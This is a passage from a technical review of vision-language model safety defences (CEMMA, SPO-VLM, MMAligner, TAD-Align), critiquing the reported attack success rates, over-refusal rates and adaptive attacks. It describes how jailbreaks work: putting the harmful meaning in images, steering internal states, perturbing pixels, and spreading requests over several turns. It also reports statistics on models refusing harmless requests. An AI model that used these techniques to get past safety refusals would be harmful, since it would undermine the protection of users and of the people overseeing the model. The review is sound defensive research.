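| Seen: related images, SafeBench | 14.3% | 0% | 0% | 88.9% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Seen: FigStep | 30.8% | 0% | 0% | 92.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Unseen: MML-WR | 62.5% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unseen: related images, MM-SafetyBench | 10.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 73.3% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Unseen: VLGuard, unsafe questions | 17.9% | 13.2% | 5.1% | 66.7% | 39.5% | 34.2% |

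CEMMA is never worse than the fixed set, but the tests are tiny. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the combined ASR for unseen attacks was 20.9% (14 of 67 answers) before training, 7.7% (6 of 78) with the fixed set and 2.5% (2 of 79) with CEMMA. The totals probably differ because the researchers excluded off-topic answers. The difference of four harmful answers between the two kinds of training could easily be chance. Judging by the percentages, LLaVA gave 15 harmful answers out of 38 with the fixed set and 13 with CEMMA on its hardest unseen test, the VLGuard questions.

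Some of the "unseen" attacks also closely resemble the training attacks. MML-WR is similar to MML-Mirror, and the related-image attacks use the same technique on different questions. Only the VLGuard questions differ much from the training attacks, and LLaVA remained easy to jailbreak on those questions.

Neither kind of training made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse any of the safe requests in the over-refusal test. But when Shi and colleagues added AdaShield, the safety instruction placed before a request, the model refused 40.0% of safe requests after training on the fixed set and 7.5% after CEMMA, compared with 20.0% without training. The test seems to have only 40 requests, but the difference between 16 refusals and 3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

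However, these safe requests come from VLGuard, which also supplied the harmless training conversations. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained on VLGuard can answer VLGuard's safe questions and still refuse most safe questions from another dataset. CEMMA would need to be tested on safe requests from another source to show that it avoids over-refusal.

Shi and colleagues also measured the finished defenders on fixed benchmarks but did not report running the attacker against them again, which is the test the loop seems designed for. A new search that ran for more rounds and could change the images would show whether three rounds of training had made successful prompts hard to find or had only removed the ones already found.

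### SPO-VLM: preferences over a steering vector

Activation steering, which MARS also uses, adds a vector to a model's internal state while it runs, without changing the weights. The vector is usually the difference between two averages. *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPO-VLM, which starts with such a vector, then improves it with preference optimisation.

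Stage I builds a vector for each of three datasets and adds them together:

$$v=\sum_{j}\alpha_j\big(\bar h_j^{+}-\bar h_j^{-}\big)$$

Here $\bar h_j^{+}$ and $\bar h_j^{-}$ are the average internal states for the positive and negative examples in dataset $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is that dataset's weight. The datasets are RealToxicityPrompts, AdvBench and Anthropic's collection of harmful requests.

Stage II trains $v$ itself with a version of PPO. Each example has a preferred answer $y_w$ and an undesired answer $y_l$. Write $h$ for the internal state at the layer where the vector goes in. The algorithm compares how much the vector changes the probability of each answer:

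$$\rho=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid h+v)}{\pi(y_w\mid h)}-\frac{\pi(y_l\mid h+v)}{\pi(y_l\mid h)}$$

If the vector makes the preferred answer 1.5 times as likely and the undesired answer half as likely, $\rho$ is 1. The denominators play the same role as the reference model in DPO, but they don't require a second model, because removing the vector restores the original.

The reward combines low toxicity, as scored by the Detoxify classifier, with a term meant to keep captions consistent with the image. As printed, that term is the negative of the image-caption similarity, which would reward captions for matching the image less. This may be a misprint, but it makes the purpose of the visual reward hard to check.

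Wu and colleagues tested the contribution of each stage on Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Test | No steering | Stage I only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, RealToxicityPrompts | 30.7 | 21.0 | 11.5 |
| ASR, AdvBench | 75.0% | 11.0% | 6.4% |
| ASR, Anthropic's harmful requests | 55.2% | 5.1% | 4.5% |

Nearly all the protection against jailbreaks comes from Stage I, which involves no preference training. It accounts for 93% of the total reduction on AdvBench and 99% on Anthropic's requests. Stage II provides about half of the improvement in toxicity, but Detoxify supplied both the training reward and the test score, so the vector may partly have learned what Detoxify fails to detect. The Stage I vector also comes from the same three datasets used for testing.

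MM-SafetyBench is a fairer test because none of its data was used to build the steering vector. On this benchmark, SPO-VLM had a lower ASR than ASTRA, an earlier steering method, on all three models tested. It also did less damage to general ability. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the MM-Vet score fell from 28.6 to 14.9 with ASTRA and to 20.2 with SPO-VLM, and on Qwen2-VL-7B it rose slightly, from 49.1 to 49.8. The ablation has no ability scores for Stage I alone, so it can't show whether the preference stage reduced the damage.

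Any run-time defence, such as a steering vector, has a further weakness in open models, because someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the defence.

### MMAligner: moving harmful image prompts across a refusal boundary

MMAligner builds a similar change into the model's weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *MMALIGNER* that a vision-language model (VLM) still has the refusal mechanism it learned from text when an image is present, but that harmful image prompts don't trigger it.

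To test this, they computed a refusal direction $\hat d$ from text prompts, much as MARS does, and shifted each model's internal states along it for 50 harmless image prompts. This caused refusals in 68% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. A shift of the same size in the opposite direction, or at a right angle, caused refusals in at most 18%.

This is good evidence that image prompts can still trigger refusal, consistent with the MARS results. It doesn't show that the model recognises every harmful image, because a model can be forced to refuse a harmless request without recognising any harm.

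Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of push to locate a refusal boundary. For 20 harmless image prompts, they find the smallest push along $\hat d$ that produces a refusal, and take the median, $\tau$. The signed distance of a prompt $x$ from the boundary is then

$$\delta(x)=\big(h(x)-\mu_{\mathrm{safe}}\big)\cdot\hat d-\tau$$

where $h(x)$ is the internal state at one chosen layer and $\mu_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is the average for harmless image prompts. A negative $\delta$ means the prompt falls short of refusal. Training moves harmful prompts across the boundary, but not far beyond it, by minimising the average of

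$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{safe}}=\lambda_1\log\big(1+e^{-\delta(x)}\big)+\lambda_2\max\big(0,\delta(x)\big)^2$$

With the paper's weights, $\lambda_1=0.5$ and $\lambda_2=0.05$, the loss is about 1.06 for a prompt two units short of the boundary. It falls to a minimum of about 0.20 at 1.2 units past the boundary, then rises to 0.26 at two units past. A separate loss keeps the internal states of harmless prompts close to their original values.

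Both parts of the safety loss are necessary. Without the term that moves prompts across the boundary, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused only 35% of harmful requests. When the term that limits how far they move was removed, the refusal rate stayed near 100% but general ability fell, most clearly on Llama 3.2 Vision. MMAligner needs only 200 harmful and 200 harmless image prompts, with no preference pairs or target answers.

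### Jailbreak results, and a baseline that used preferences

The main jailbreak test covers text-template, FigStep and persuasion attacks from JailBreakV. The table shows average results across LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. CMRM is the method by Liu, Shang and colleagues that subtracts the shift caused by an image.

| Defence | Refusal rate | Harmless answers |
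|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 76.2% |
| SFT on the same small dataset | 52.7% | 77.9% |
| SafeVLM, steering | 67.0% | 80.7% |
| Projector-only tuning | 71.7% | 78.5% |
| CMRM, steering | 80.8% | 88.2% |
| ShiftDC, steering | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| ASTRA, steering | 81.4% | 88.4% |
| DREAM, SFT then DPO | 87.2% | 96.3% |
| MMAligner | 98.5% | 99.0% |

DREAM is the only baseline here that used preference training. Its code wasn't public, so Zhang and colleagues built a simplified version by running SFT and then DPO on its published dataset. This version did better than all four steering methods and projector-only tuning. They don't report results for SFT alone, so we can't tell how much DPO contributed.

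MMAligner beats DREAM by 11 points in refusals but by less than 3 in harmless answers. The refusal judge also counted cautions, generic information and plain image descriptions as refusals. In two of the researchers' examples, LLaVA-NeXT trained with MMAligner only describes the harmful image, which is safe but closer to evasion than to a clear refusal.

The averages also give each type of attack equal weight, even though the test set had, judging from the percentages, about 177 templates, 22 FigStep prompts and 13 persuasion prompts. On the templates alone, MMAligner's refusal rate was 95.6% and DREAM's was 93.2%, so most of the gap between their averages comes from the other 35 or so prompts.

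The steering baselines may be weaker than they should be. Zhang and colleagues used the same strength setting for all four methods, and these cut scores on MMBench, a test of general ability, by 21% to 32%. When Liu, Shang and colleagues tested CMRM themselves, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on ScienceQA fell by less than two points.

MMAligner lowered the average MMBench score by only about 1.1 points. Refusals of harmless image prompts rose from zero to 1.7% on LLaVA-NeXT and from 1.7% to 3.3% on Llama 3.2 Vision, probably one more refusal out of 60 for each model. That's encouraging, but the example prompts, about vaccination and economic growth, are much easier to tell from harmful requests than the questions in MOSSBench.

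Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the protected models on 1,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's instruction data, as a developer adapting a model might. Afterwards, the models with MMAligner still refused 83% of harmful requests on MM-SafetyBench, compared with 44% for those with SFT. The test did not include DREAM, so we don't know how well safety learned from preferences would survive the same fine-tuning.

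### Adaptive attacks on MMAligner

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the finished models with full knowledge of the defence. A steering attack changes the model's internal states directly to push them away from refusal, while an image attack adjusts the image's pixels for the same purpose. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model didn't refuse and Llama Guard 3 Vision judged the answer harmful.

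| Model | Steering: not refused | Steering: judged harmful | Altered image: not refused | Altered image: judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the answers that were neither refusals nor harmful to "output collapse", in which the attack makes the model produce incoherent text. But they assign that label using only Llama Guard's verdict, without checking whether the text makes sense. Hu and colleagues had found that this classifier misses most unsafe answers when the danger is in the image. Some of the supposedly collapsed answers could therefore be successful jailbreaks, which would put the true ASR of the image attack on LLaVA-NeXT between 5% and 20%.

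All the results are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 requests per model. Zero successes in 20 attempts is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 14%.

The image attack was also fairly weak. It took ten gradient steps, could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, and tried to move the internal state instead of making a harmful answer more likely. Zhang and colleagues partly attribute the low ASR to the gradient becoming very weak between the chosen layer and the pixels. If so, the attack may have failed to find images that work. Zhang and colleagues list pixel changes aimed at the image encoder among the risks outside MMAligner's scope.

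### Conversations of several turns

Most safety pairs contain a single request, but a user can work towards a harmful goal over several messages that each look acceptable. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, tested whether training on single requests still helps against this. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several existing methods and measured the ASR on JailBreakV and on eight-turn conversations from SafeMT, a test of dialogue safety. TAD-Align is their own method, and MM-DPO trains on human rankings along several dimensions.

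| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ASR, JailBreakV | ASR, eight-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | 48.9% |
| RLHF-V | 54.3% | 42.6% |
| Safe RLHF-V | 43.8% | 42.2% |
| MM-DPO | 33.8% | 44.8% |
| SPA-VL | 21.5% | 30.9% |
| TAD-Align | 11.9% | 28.1% |

Training on SPA-VL's preferences reduced successful attacks by about half on JailBreakV and by more than a third in conversations. Some of the protection therefore carries over, but the model still failed in almost a third of the conversations. Safe RLHF-V barely changed the JailBreakV result, which is disappointing for a method that trains a separate network to detect harm.

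The gains from SPA-VL came with a loss of helpfulness. When GPT-4o compared the answers in these conversations for helpfulness, it preferred the trained model's in only 33.5% of cases. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, training on SPA-VL also raised refusals of harmless requests from 8.5% to 17.5% on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. TAD-Align lowered them to 7.5%.

TAD-Align begins with SFT on about 500 examples, mostly refusals, and then uses group-relative rewards, as SafeGRPO does, on conversations that language models generated. InternVL3-78B scores each turn for helpfulness and safety. Turns on which the model behaves inconsistently get more weight, according to

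$$U_t=\mathrm{Var}_t\; e^{-\bar r_t}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the variance of the safety scores over eight attempts at turn $t$ and $\bar r_t$ is their average. Zhu and colleagues say the exponential also deals with turns on which the model is always unsafe. The formula does the opposite. If all eight attempts get the same low score, the variance is zero, so $U_t$ is zero and the turn gets the smallest possible weight. SafeGRPO likewise learns nothing in such cases.

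TAD-Align is trained on whole conversations, but its ASR in the SafeMT test is less than three points lower than SPA-VL's. TAD-Align's main advantage in that test is that it gives more helpful answers. Its larger lead on JailBreakV is harder to interpret because some of its training scenarios came from that dataset.

### Reasoning with image tools

Newer VLMs can also call tools that crop, mark up or analyse a picture while they work on a problem. Tian and colleagues found that seven released models were harder to jailbreak when they used an image tool to solve an unrelated, harmless visual problem before each harmful question from MM-SafetyBench. The tool never processed the harmful picture.

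| Model | ASR, direct question | ASR, after a text-only turn | ASR, after using an image tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2% | 33.2% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.6% | 38.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.1% | 38.1% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.0% | 44.1% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.1% | 43.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 41.6% | 44.1% | 34.7% |
| Pixtral Large | 54.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |

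Replacing the tool's harmless result made little difference, which suggests that the content of the result does not explain the model's safer behaviour. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the ASR was 24.8% after a harmless replacement image, 26.2% after one that looked unsafe, and 25.7% after a blank or noisy one. Tian and colleagues propose that calling a tool shifts the model's internal state towards safer behaviour, much as a steering vector does.

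This makes it harder to predict a deployed system's safety from tests that use only direct questions. The change in use helped here, but eight-turn conversations suggest that such changes can also expose weaknesses. The experiment compared ways of using finished models, not models before and after safety training, so it doesn't show whether tools would add to the protection from preference pairs or overlap with it. An attacker who controls the conversation could also skip the harmless problem.

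### Hosted models

Images also weaken refusal in recent hosted models. Zhang and colleagues sent 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini-3-Flash, once as text and once with part of the meaning in an image. GPT-5.4-mini's refusal rate fell from 83.0% to 57.0%, and Gemini-3-Flash's from 69.0% to 46.9%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell from 82.0% to 49.8%.

A lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean more harmful answers, and the image versions may have seemed milder. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out a difference in meaning by asking both hosted models whether the two prompts in each pair had the same intent. Each model answered yes for at least 97% of the harmful pairs. But the instructions for this check included only the text of the image version, which often lacks the harmful phrase, so such high agreement casts doubt on the check.

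Of the four open models' answers that weren't refusals, 83% to 98% at least partly addressed the harmful request. That is better evidence that the images weakened refusal without hiding the request, but it doesn't cover GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini-3-Flash. The comparison also can't show how safety training contributed in these two hosted models, because it doesn't include versions of them without that training.
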